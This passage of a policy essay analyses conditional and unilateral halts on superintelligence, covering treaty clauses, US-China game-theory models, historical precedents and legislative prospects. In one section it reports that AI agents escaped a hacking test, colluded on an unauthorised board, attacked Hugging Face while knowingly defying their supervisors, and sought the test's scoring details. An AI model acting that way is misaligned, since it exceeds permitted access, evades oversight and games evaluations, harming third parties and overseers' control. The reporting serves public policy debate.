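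Some heads of AI companies have made their support for slowing down conditional on other countries doing the same. According to Sanders's office, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were also pausing. A month later Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow development if other countries did too.

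In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Whether it pauses now depends on its rivals' progress, which it can't control, as well as on its own precautions, so the policy is least likely to apply when the race is close. If two companies with the same policy were level, neither would have to stop.

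By September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He also worried that not building the technology would put it in the hands of authoritarian powers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with principles for legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), these include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei added that Anthropic had delayed the first training stage of its next model by at least six weeks.

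In the same essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This is compatible with his February remark, which was about slowing down rather than pausing, but it makes his support for a conditional halt doubtful. Even if China stopped too, which would remove his concern about authoritarian states, he would still have his other reasons, that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely.

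A company that supports a halt conditionally gives up nothing until the condition is met, and no company can meet it alone. A bill that took effect only when China adopted similar rules would test how sincere that support is. Hassabis could back it without putting Google at a disadvantage to China, and if he refused, that would suggest foreign competition was not his only concern.

### Who decides whether the condition is met

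The European Union once made a climate target depend on a vague condition that politicians had to judge. In 2007 EU leaders promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 20% between 1990 and 2020, whatever other countries did. They offered 30% if other developed countries made "comparable" cuts and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately. Many countries made pledges around the Copenhagen climate summit of 2009, but the EU never decided that they were good enough, and the target stayed at 20%. By 2020 emissions had fallen by about 31%, helped by the pandemic. The EU could have kept the larger promise, and the condition had mainly given governments that disliked the larger cut a reason to wait.

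A named official can be just as unreliable. Under the Pressler Amendment of 1985, the United States could give Pakistan military aid only if the president certified every year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Presidents Reagan and Bush certified this while Pakistan was helping Afghan fighters against the Soviet army. Bush stopped in 1990, after the Soviet withdrawal, although Pakistan's nuclear programme had been advancing for years. A president who wanted a trade deal with Beijing could be equally lenient in certifying a Chinese halt.

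For the global minimum tax, each country declares that its rules qualify, and other governments can challenge the claim before its law goes on a public list. This works because the rules are published and companies' accounts can be checked. The same process would work for checking the text of a law against superintelligence, but not for checking whether the law is obeyed.

It would probably be best for a technical body to report publicly on the facts, such as the number of chips a country has declared, the number inspectors have counted and whether any large site has refused access. Elected politicians would then decide what to do. The body should accept any rule that has the required effect, because China might order its developers to stop through a Communist Party directive. Under S. 4214, only statutes and regulations count, so a directive would not qualify even if Chinese companies obeyed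 it.

### How long to wait for an answer

A pause that can lapse needs a deadline. The estimates of follower lag above suggest how long it should be. Take the earlier model again, with a lag of six months and superintelligence 24 months away. If the American pause lasts *T* months and *T* is more than six, China's lead when it ends is

*s* × (*T* − 6),

measured in months of progress at the old pace, where *s* is China's speed as a fraction of that pace. Superintelligence then arrives when the faster of the two countries reaches it. The delay is *T* months if the Americans get there first. If China does, it is the delay from the earlier table, which is 30 months at half speed and six at full speed.

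| Length of pause | China's lead at half speed | Delay at half speed | China's lead at full speed | Delay at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | None | 6 months | None | 6 months |
| 12 months | 3 months | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 24 months | 9 months | 24 months | 18 months | 6 months |

If China keeps up the old pace, extending a pause beyond six months gains no more time and only gives China a lead. If China moves at half speed, each month of pause delays superintelligence by another month. A government that does not know China's speed could set a deadline of six to 12 months and extend it if the evidence showed that China was slow. The table leaves out the chips that American companies would accumulate during the pause and any later copying between the two countries.

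The deadline also has to be long enough for the other country to act. A Chinese directive could come within weeks, but data centre inspections need negotiated rules and trained staff. The law could set a short deadline for the ban and a longer one for the inspections.

The rules for withdrawing also matter. Under the popular vote compact, a state that withdraws in the last six months of a presidential term remains bound until the next president is chosen, so it cannot leave because it dislikes the likely winner. A halt law could require 90 days' notice before development resumes, which would give both governments time to settle a dispute.

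### One clause in three scenarios

Suppose that Congress passed a law with these terms:

1. Nobody in the United States may train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, starting on the day the law passes.
2. China has nine months to adopt a limit with the same effect and admit foreign inspectors to its largest data centres.
3. A technical commission then reports every six months on whether China is keeping to the limit.
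4. If China misses the deadline or the commission finds a breach, the American limit ends after 90 days unless Congress votes to keep it.
5. The United States sells China no AI chips until it complies.

**China adopts the limit.** China issues an order in the sixth month and admits inspectors in the eighth. The American limit stays in force and chip sales to China resume. Resuming sales is risky because the chips would help China move faster if it later left the arrangement. Access to data centres in the United States would be a safer reward, since the US government could withdraw it. The clause names only China, so a developer in France could continue. Congress would need to add other countries as they approached the frontier.

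**China refuses.** If China has set no limit by the end of the ninth month, American companies resume work at the end of the twelfth. On the table's figures, the world gains 12 months if China moved at half speed. If China kept its old pace, the world gains six months and China reaches superintelligence first. The ban on chip sales therefore punishes China and also makes the slower pace more likely. Congress would have to choose between letting work resume and continuing the halt alone, and companies with idle staff and chips would lobby hard to resume.

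If China adopted the limit but hid the 1.5% of its chips that the AI Futures Project expects a search to miss, it would have about 30,000 H100-equivalents for a secret project. Suppose the project starts just after one report, the next report exposes it six months later, and American companies then wait out the 90 days' notice. At the rate used earlier for an H100, the hidden chips would perform about 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP in those nine months, which is nearly three times the limit but only a little over half the estimate for Grok 4. A model trained with that much compute could still be dangerous if training methods had improved a great deal in the meantime. A secret site with 300,000 chips would be far more worrying, though its power consumption would also make it easier to find.

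A false accusation may be the greater danger over a long period. If the commission wrongly reported a breach 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm in 40 reports, which is 20 years' worth, would be

1 − 0.95^40 ≈ 87%.

An automatic lapse would therefore probably end the halt long before the 20 years in ControlAI's plan were over, even if no country cheated. Congress could instead write the law so that a first finding of a breach stops chip sales and brings in more inspectors, and the American limit ends only if the next report confirms the breach. If the two reports' errors were independent, the chance of ending the limit by mistake would fall to about 10%. But a real cheater would have up to 15 months before American companies resumed, enough time for the 30,000 hidden chips to perform about 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

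## Does halting first help or hurt the negotiation of a treaty?

A government that makes its halt conditional keeps something to bargain with. ControlAI wants Britain to ban superintelligence regardless of what other countries do, and expects this to bring a treaty closer. Critics of unconditional halts expect the opposite, because a country that has already stopped gives the others less reason to sign.

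### The case against going first

A country mainly wants a treaty to secure the other side's restraint. If the United States had already stopped, China would have that restraint without a treaty, and signing would only add obligations. China could also use the time to catch up with American developers, whose lead recent estimates put at several months, and then pass them. The United States might therefore be behind by the time talks became serious.

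The economist Michael Hoel modeled a version of this problem in 1991 for pollution that crosses borders. In his model, two countries each pay for their own emission cuts and benefit from the total. If one country cuts more than its own interest requires and the two never negotiate, the other cuts a little less because the problem has shrunk, but total emissions still fall. If they do negotiate, the country that cut more enters the talks in a weaker position, and the treaty can leave total emissions higher than if that country had waited.

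A small example, not from Hoel, shows how this can happen. Countries A and B can each cut up to 10 units. Each unit costs the country that cuts it 10 and is worth 6 to each country. Neither would cut alone, because the cost would exceed its own benefit. But if both cut all 10 units, each gains 20 × 6 − 10 × 10 = 20, so both have a reason to sign a treaty.

Now suppose that A cuts 5 units before the talks and will keep doing so even if they fail. B gets 5 × 6 = 30 for doing nothing, which is more than the 20 it would get from the full treaty, so it will sign only on better terms. Economists often predict such terms with a formula by the mathematician John Nash, in which the parties settle on the deal that maximises the product of their gains over having no deal. Here A cuts 10 units, B cuts *x*, and the product is

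(6*x* − 20) × (30 − 4*x*),

which is largest when *x* is about 5.4. The treaty produces 15.4 units of cuts instead of 20.

Hoel's result depends on assumptions that fit a superintelligence halt unevenly:

- **The early cut is permanent.** If A could credibly threaten to reverse it, B would have nothing to fall back on. Congress can repeal a halt, so the United States could still offer to give up its right to resume.
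- **Each country knows what the other wants.** An early cut therefore reveals nothing about A's intentions. The case for going first depends on the opposite assumption.
- **Emissions add up.** Every unit cut reduces the harm a little. The danger from superintelligence depends on the fastest developer, so a unilateral halt may do less for the world than an emission cut, and more for the rival.

A country that halts can also bargain with more than its own restraint, such as access to chips. Chip access may be losing its value as a bargaining tool for the United States. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* quotes Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, as saying that China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it is trying to build its own, though he thinks China is many years behind.

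### The case for going first

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that rivals can restrain themselves without a written treaty, each holding back as long as the other does. In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood turned a similar idea into a procedure he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. A government announces a series of small concessions, carries them out on schedule and invites its rival to respond. If the rival does, the next concessions are larger. Each step must be easy for the rival to check and must leave the country taking it able to defend itself.

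Osgood's rules support only some kinds of halt. A compute register or a six-month pause with a published end date would be the sort of step he had in mind. A country that permanently banned frontier training would make its largest concession first and have little to add if China responded.

Both proposals work partly because actions can reveal intentions. Taking a step that requires sacrifice is better evidence that a government wants a treaty than saying so, because a government that planned to cheat would be less likely to make the sacrifice. Economists call such a step a costly signal, and the political scientist Andrew Kydd applied the idea to the Cold War in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005).

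Suppose China thinks there is a 30% chance that the United States would keep to a joint halt. It also thinks that a sincere American government would halt first with a probability of 60%, and an insincere one with a probability of 10%. If the United States then halts, China should raise its estimate of American sincerity to

(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 72%.

A speech in favour of a treaty would raise the estimate much less. If 90% of sincere governments and 80% of insincere ones would give one, the estimate rises only to about 33%.

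A halt that cost the United States 2% of GDP would be an expensive way to fake interest in a treaty, but China might still attribute it to something else. Many American voters worry about jobs and electricity bills, and if Congress passed a halt for their sake, China would learn little from it about how the United States would treat an agreement.

A country that halts first can also ask others to accept limits it already follows. India has long refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, complaining that it allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons and forbids everyone else to have them. Chinese negotiators could make the same complaint if Washington demanded limits on Chinese laboratories while American companies trained ever larger models.

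### Two games

Whether the rival follows depends on which outcome it likes best. Suppose the United States and China can each race or halt, and a joint halt is worth 0 to both. A country that builds superintelligence first and keeps it under control gains 10, while the other loses 10. If the system escapes control, both lose 90. When both race, each has an even chance of building it first. Assume for now that the risk of losing control is the same whether one country races or both do.

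If that risk is 5%, China's expected result from racing alone is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5. The United States, having halted, gets −0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = −14. If both race, the chances of winning and losing cancel out, and each country's expected result is −0.05 × 90 = −4.5. Each cell gives the American result, then the Chinese one.

| Risk of losing control: 5% | China halts | China races |
|---|---|---|
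| **United States halts** | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| **United States races** | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The United States and China each do better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint halt to a joint race. If the United States halts first, China keeps racing and no longer has a reason to sign a treaty. China would have gained 4.5 by moving from a joint race to a joint halt, but after an American halt it would lose 5 by signing.

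At a risk of 20%, the same calculations give a different game.

| Risk of losing control: 20% | China halts | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States halts** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **United States races** | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game. Winning the race is no longer worth the danger, so a joint halt is the best outcome for both countries. But a country that halts while the other races gets −26, instead of the −18 it would get by racing too, so both could keep racing because each expects the other to. If the United States halts and China believes the halt will last, China's best reply is to halt as well.

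### How belief about risk decides the game

Let *p* be the probability of losing control, *G* the gain from winning the race with the system under control, and *L* the loss if control fails. Once its competitor has halted, a country expects (1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L* from racing on and 0 from stopping. It stops when

*p* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*).

With *G* = 10 and *L* = 90, the threshold is 10%. Scher and colleagues report that many people think the chance of extinction from AI is around 10%, which would leave a government with these payoffs almost indifferent. The threshold depends heavily on the size of the prize, *G*. It would be 25% if *G* were 30 and about 1% if *G* were 1.

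President Trump talks as though the prize for winning the AI race were enormous. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he repeated to reporters in November that "whoever wins SI wins" (SI is his administration's term for AI). But Scher and colleagues point out that a halt would also address dangers other than loss of control, such as mass unemployment, war between great powers and the misuse of AI by terrorists. A government that worries about these has a larger *L*, or a smaller *G*, than one that thinks only of the race.

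The two governments may also disagree about the risk. If American officials put it at 20% and Chinese officials at 5%, an American halt leaves China racing, and the United States is worse off by its own estimate (−26 instead of −18). But Beijing might take the danger more seriously if Washington closed profitable projects because of it, since American companies have the most capable models and know the most about how they misbehave. Beijing might equally conclude that the Americans had run into technical trouble and wanted everyone else to wait.

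Even in an assurance game, China has to believe that the American halt will last. Let *t* be the probability China assigns to that. At a risk of 20%, China's expected payoff is −26 × (1 − *t*) if it stops and −10*t* − 18 × (1 − *t*) if it races, so it should stop if *t* is above 8 ÷ 18, or 44%. The American halt in the signalling example, which raised China's confidence to 72%, would be enough, but the speech would not. At a risk of 12%, just above the threshold, China would need to be about 81% confident, so even the American halt would not be enough.

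### Research on AI races

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that governments are in something like the assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They reason that anyone who expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage should also expect a race for it to risk war between great powers, loss of control and damage to democracy. On this view, a large *G* brings a large *L*. The argument is persuasive about war, since a country about to lose everything has a reason to attack first. It is weaker about loss of control, because a government can believe that superintelligence would be powerful and that its own engineers could manage it.

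In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, China signs a treaty because it is losing the race. The model supports this. If China had only a one in four chance of winning, a joint race at a 5% risk would be worth −9.25 to it instead of −4.5, so it would want a treaty about twice as much. A unilateral American halt would remove that reason to sign.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would sabotage a rival's project if it threatened to make the rival dominant. If so, a country that halts first has another way to discourage the others. The effect in the model is small, because stopping a project also prevents it from escaping control. If sabotage succeeded half the time and a ruined project left its owner worse off by 2, the threshold would fall only from 10% to 8%. Sabotage could also start a war.

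In an older model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, having more competitors can lead each one to take less care. If so, the danger should fall when one competitor leaves. Suppose the risk is 20% when both countries race but only 5% when China races alone, since it can then take more care. If the United States halts, China gets 5 by carrying on and 0 by halting too, so it carries on. The United States then gets −14, which is worse than a joint halt but better than the −18 from a joint race.

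Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and whoever swerves loses. Halting first would be the right choice for a country that expected its rival to race whatever happened, but it would make a treaty less likely. Halting first can therefore have opposite effects on the risk and on the negotiations, and much of the debate does not distinguish between the two.

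### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, has shown that fear of a catastrophe can make cooperation easier, but only when people know how much they must do to avoid it. In an experiment he published with Astrid Dannenberg in 2012, groups of ten players could pay into a common fund, and everyone lost money if the group's total fell short of a threshold. When the players knew the threshold, cooperation was almost assured, and uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. When they knew only a range for the threshold, cooperation collapsed.

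When players know the threshold, one player who holds back can cause the disaster, but when they don't, holding back a little only makes the disaster a little more likely, so each player is tempted to save money and hope to avoid it. In a 2014 experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg found that players often cooperated again once the range of possible thresholds was narrow enough.

Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, so if Barrett's results carry over, each government will be tempted to allow one more large run, hoping the danger lies further off. Research that showed where the danger begins might then do more for a treaty than an early halt. A country could do both by publishing the evidence that led it to stop. But the experiments involved students and modest sums, and governments can inspect and punish one another in ways that laboratory players usually cannot.

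### Three precedents

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile, without waiting for the Soviet Union. The Soviet government dropped its objections to a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. This is the best example in favour of halting first. But the convention has no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in that programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The renunciation helped to produce a treaty but did not convince the Soviet Union that the United States was sincere. Nixon also gave up little, since the United States had nuclear weapons and his advisers doubted that biological weapons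 were of much military use.

**Nuclear tests, 1985–87.** Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, invited the United States to do the same, and extended the moratorium several times. The Reagan administration refused, saying that it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and that the Soviets had rushed through a series of their own just before stopping. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during the moratorium, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. As in the prisoner's dilemma, a rival that prefers to continue whatever the other side does will not follow a unilateral halt. The moratorium did lead the Soviet authorities to let American seismologists set up instruments near their main test site in 1986, which showed that they would accept foreign monitoring on their own territory.

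**CFC aerosols, 1978.** The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, in 1978. Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans, but the European Community agreed only to cut its use of CFCs in aerosols by 30%. The worldwide treaty, the Montreal Protocol, followed in 1987, after scientists had discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica. American CFC producers began supporting international limits in 1986, partly because they feared another domestic law that would bind them and not their foreign competitors. National law can therefore lead companies to want a treaty. But aerosol makers already had cheap substitutes, which frontier AI companies do not, and the protocol also relied on trade restrictions against countries that did not join.

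Counted generously, going first worked in two of the three cases, but that is very weak evidence of how often it works. Two successes in three would come up about 19% of the time if the success rate were 30%, and about 24% of the time if it were 90%. The cases are also famous, and gestures that other governments ignored are less likely to be remembered. Other events could explain the result in each case, and none of the governments gave up a technology that it expected to decide who would be the leading power.

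### Where the talks between the United States and China stand

China's Commerce Ministry announced on 24 September 2026 that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI as part of their trade negotiations, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. At a summit in Washington that week, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the talks and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Mint's *US-China AI hotline*).

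The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The name is misleading for anyone who wants a halt, because the administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, without adopting it.

On 10 November, Bessent said that the next session would deal with a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents and the sharing of testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted a week later that public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

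Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put this in a written statement (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither has explained how anyone would monitor it. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but the two sides announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Washington had tightened its restrictions on AI chips days before the meeting.

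The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next session of the dialogue would take place on 27 November. By early December, neither government appeared to have published an account of the session. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

The subjects the governments have announced do not include a limit on training, and American officials describe the race much like a prisoner's dilemma. Bessent told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead". Trump said that both he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they destroyed trillions of dollars of value. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit's modest results may be close to the most that relations allow, because China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident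 channel*).

The talks give both countries a reason to pass domestic incident-reporting laws first. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would need to require its own companies to report serious incidents before it could warn the other. California, New York and Illinois already have such laws. Requiring these reports is a much smaller step than a halt, and it gives the rival no advantage.

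Gilad Abiri (2026), writing in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, proposes that the dialogue next cover what developers must do before they release a system. China already checks some AI services before release, and the American state laws do not require such checks. China could therefore ask the United States to match a rule that China already applies at home.

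## Which country could halt first?

The talks between Washington and Beijing have not reached limits on training, so a halt in the next year or two would probably have to start in one country. The best candidate would host enough frontier development for a halt to matter, be politically able to pass a ban, and have some leverage over the countries that carried on. No country meets all three conditions. The United States has the development and the leverage, but its president opposes restraint. Britain could legislate quickly but has much less frontier development to halt.

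### The break-in behind the bills

OpenAI's agents escaped their hacking test and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be looking mainly for information on how the test's scoring software worked. Axios reported that the agents acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions.

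Both sponsors used the incident to make their case. Sobel called it an early warning shot in PoliticsHome, and Sanders cited it when he announced his bill on 3 September, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

But the idea of a ban predates the break-in. On 8 January, a member of the House of Lords urged the government to prevent superintelligence from being developed in Britain (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Three weeks later, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who thanked ControlAI for its support, asked ministers about an international moratorium (Parallel Parliament, 2026). ControlAI's draft bill dates from May.

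By September, more than 125 British parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's campaign. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* estimates that over 10,000 emails from the group's subscribers persuaded only about five to ten of them, so its private briefings for lawmakers probably persuaded most of the others. The campaign was already prepared when the break-in gave it a vivid example and a good moment to act.

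### Britain since September

Sobel presented his bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. The letter asking Burnham to support it followed on 11 September. Its signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). The signatories came from several parties, including Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party. They also asked Burnham to pursue a treaty while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

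The government refused to back the bill but left room for narrower measures against risks to national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). In October, ministers proposed a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give them broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). The clause would reach further abroad than Sobel's bill, but inspecting a company is much milder than forbidding its work. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

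The second reading of Sobel's bill was due on Friday 13 November. Ten Minute Rule bills are taken after those of MPs who won a place in a ballot, and once time runs out a single MP can block a bill by calling "Object". By early December, no news outlet appeared to have reported a debate on Sobel's bill.

Burnham then changed his position. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that AI was near a tipping point, citing a letter in which the AI Security Institute wrote of current safety techniques that "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems" (The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). He also disclosed that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, which had taken some services offline.

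According to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, Burnham will respond by chairing a new Cabinet committee on AI and seeking a "Manchester Compact" among the G20 countries, built on four guardrails: human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* gives 27–28 November 2027 as the date of the summit meant to agree the compact.

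None of the guardrails is a ban. But if humans must always keep control, and nobody can show that today's methods would control much stronger systems, it seems to follow that nobody should build such systems until the methods improve. Burnham has accepted most of Sobel's account of the problem but not his solution.

### The United States after the midterms

Sanders introduced his bill in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, was among the original sponsors. The Los Angeles Times reported that some employees of AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke for himself. The newspaper considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules.

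In November the Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Ansari then called for the party to put a pause and a ban at the top of its agenda "on day 1". On 2 December, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. Both bills expire with the old Congress in January, when Sanders plans to reintroduce his.

The new Democratic majority is large, but it could not enact a pause without Republican votes. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so even a united Democratic party would need four Republicans. President Trump would presumably veto a pause, since his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released, according to The Standard. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so the Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and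 up to 31 Republican representatives. Congress overrode Trump once in his first term, on the annual defence bill, which had overwhelming support in both parties.

Democrats are not united on a halt either. Lau and colleagues report that the party's leaders have yet to settle which committees should handle AI. A new cross-party AI caucus of more than two dozen House members wants to curb the dangers without sacrificing American leadership, which is hard to combine with a unilateral pause. Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, shares Sanders's opposition to data centres, but too few elected Republicans have joined him to change the count.

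A mandatory American pause is therefore unlikely before a new president takes office in January 2029, unless Trump changes his mind. If superintelligence were 24 months away, as in the earlier example, that would be too late.

### What voters support, and at what price

Polls have found majorities for a ban, though campaign groups commissioned the best-known ones. In January 2025, YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, and 60% favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI. 87% wanted a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release. The British public would therefore accept licensing more readily than prohibition.

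In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, 64% thought developers should either never build superhuman AI or not build it until they had proved it safe and controllable. Those who want proof first support something like the American bill's pause, but not necessarily its permanent ban.

These questions did not mention the drawbacks of a ban. Gallup came closer in spring 2025, when it asked 3,128 American adults to choose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if that meant slower development, and developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Respondents chose keeping the rules by 80% to 9%. But 79% also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. A rule that slows every country satisfies both preferences, but a halt that lets China catch up does not.

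Politicians mostly quote figures about issues other than superintelligence. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders told the Senate 70% of Americans oppose AI data centres in their communities and 81% think Congress does too little to regulate AI. He also said 46 of 47 communities had voted to limit data centres. Landes gives a lower count, with about 33 of roughly 45 local measures passing. Those voters were avoiding higher bills and noise, whereas a ban on superintelligence would require voters to give something up.

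Switzerland's referendums on nuclear power suggest how voters might respond to a proposed halt on AI. In 2016 the Swiss voted on closing their nuclear plants early. An October poll put support at 57%, but opponents campaigned on electricity imports and the compensation plant owners would claim, and in November 54% voted against. Six months later, 58% approved an energy law that banned new plants and let the old ones run. If opinion on AI behaves similarly, a cap on new training could survive a campaign that would defeat a proposal to withdraw models people already use.

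Opponents of the American bill already argue that it threatens existing products. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) contends that, by the sponsors' own account, systems now in use have the traits the bill would forbid. Whether this is right depends on how the bill treats precursors such as deception, and sponsors who want to keep public support should make that clear.

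### The candidates compared

| Candidate | Development worth stopping | Could it pass a ban? | Leverage over others |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nearly all frontier models | Unlikely before 2029 | Very strong: chips, cloud companies, the leading models |
| China | The closest followers | Within weeks, if its leaders wanted one | Strong over Washington, weak over others |
| Britain | Google DeepMind's London teams | Quickly, with government support | Testing expertise; chairs the G20 in 2027 |
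| European Union | Little, mainly Mistral in France | Slowly | Access to its market |
| Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea | Little | At home, fairly easily; a chip embargo, hardly | Strong on paper, but exposed to retaliation |

**China** could probably stop its large AI companies as quickly as it shut down Bitcoin mining in 2021. Its government ordered a crackdown that May, and researchers at Cambridge University estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell from about 44% that month to nothing in July. By September, the United States had become the largest host, and covert miners had brought China's share back to roughly a fifth. Large AI training runs are harder to hide than mining machines.

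China's leaders show no sign of wanting to halt first. *AI Bill* (2026), published by the small British outlet Stanisland Magazine, reports that after Amodei's September essay a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said "fearmongering" would only disrupt global AI governance. It also quotes Xi Jinping as saying that AI will "always remain under human control", which could be a demand or a forecast. If it is a demand, Xi and Burnham have endorsed the same principle. By halting first, China would gain considerable leverage over the United States, because fear of China is the main American argument against halting, and a Chinese halt that foreigners could inspect would answer that argument.

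**Britain** can legislate faster than any other democracy on the list. Parliament met on a Saturday in April 2025 and that day passed a law letting ministers take control of the Scunthorpe steelworks. The obstacle to Sobel's bill is that the government does not want it.

Britain's leverage comes from expertise. A minister told the Lords in June that the AI Security Institute was one of a handful of organisations to receive Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). But the institute depends on companies' goodwill, as the MP Iqbal Mohamed pointed out in a December 2025 debate (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The October clause would reduce that dependence, at least for companies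 that want to operate in Britain.

Britain's spending on AI gives it much less influence. The same minister put the country's investment in its own AI capabilities at £1.6 billion, about a three-hundredth of what four American companies planned to invest in 2026. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the journalist Tom Ough's suggestion that Britain could close the gap by building on open-weight models and massively expanding its data centres. That might give Britain more to bargain with, but it would also create an industry with a strong reason to oppose a ban.

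**The European Union** already has a list of forbidden uses of AI in Article 5 of its AI Act, and the European Commission must consider every year whether to amend that list. Adding superintelligence would require a new law, and the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. Four member states with more than 35% of the EU's population can block a law. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy jointly resisted binding rules for general-purpose models, the kind now closest to superintelligence. Those three countries have almost half the EU's population, so they would need only one more state to block a ban. The EU could offer other countries access to its market of 450 million people, but American companies might rather lose that market for a while than stop their most valuable research.

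**The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea** could easily prohibit superintelligence at home, but they have more power through the chip supply. The leading chips depend on ASML's machines from the Netherlands, TSMC's factories in Taiwan, and memory from South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung. An embargo by any of the three countries would threaten future models much more than today's.

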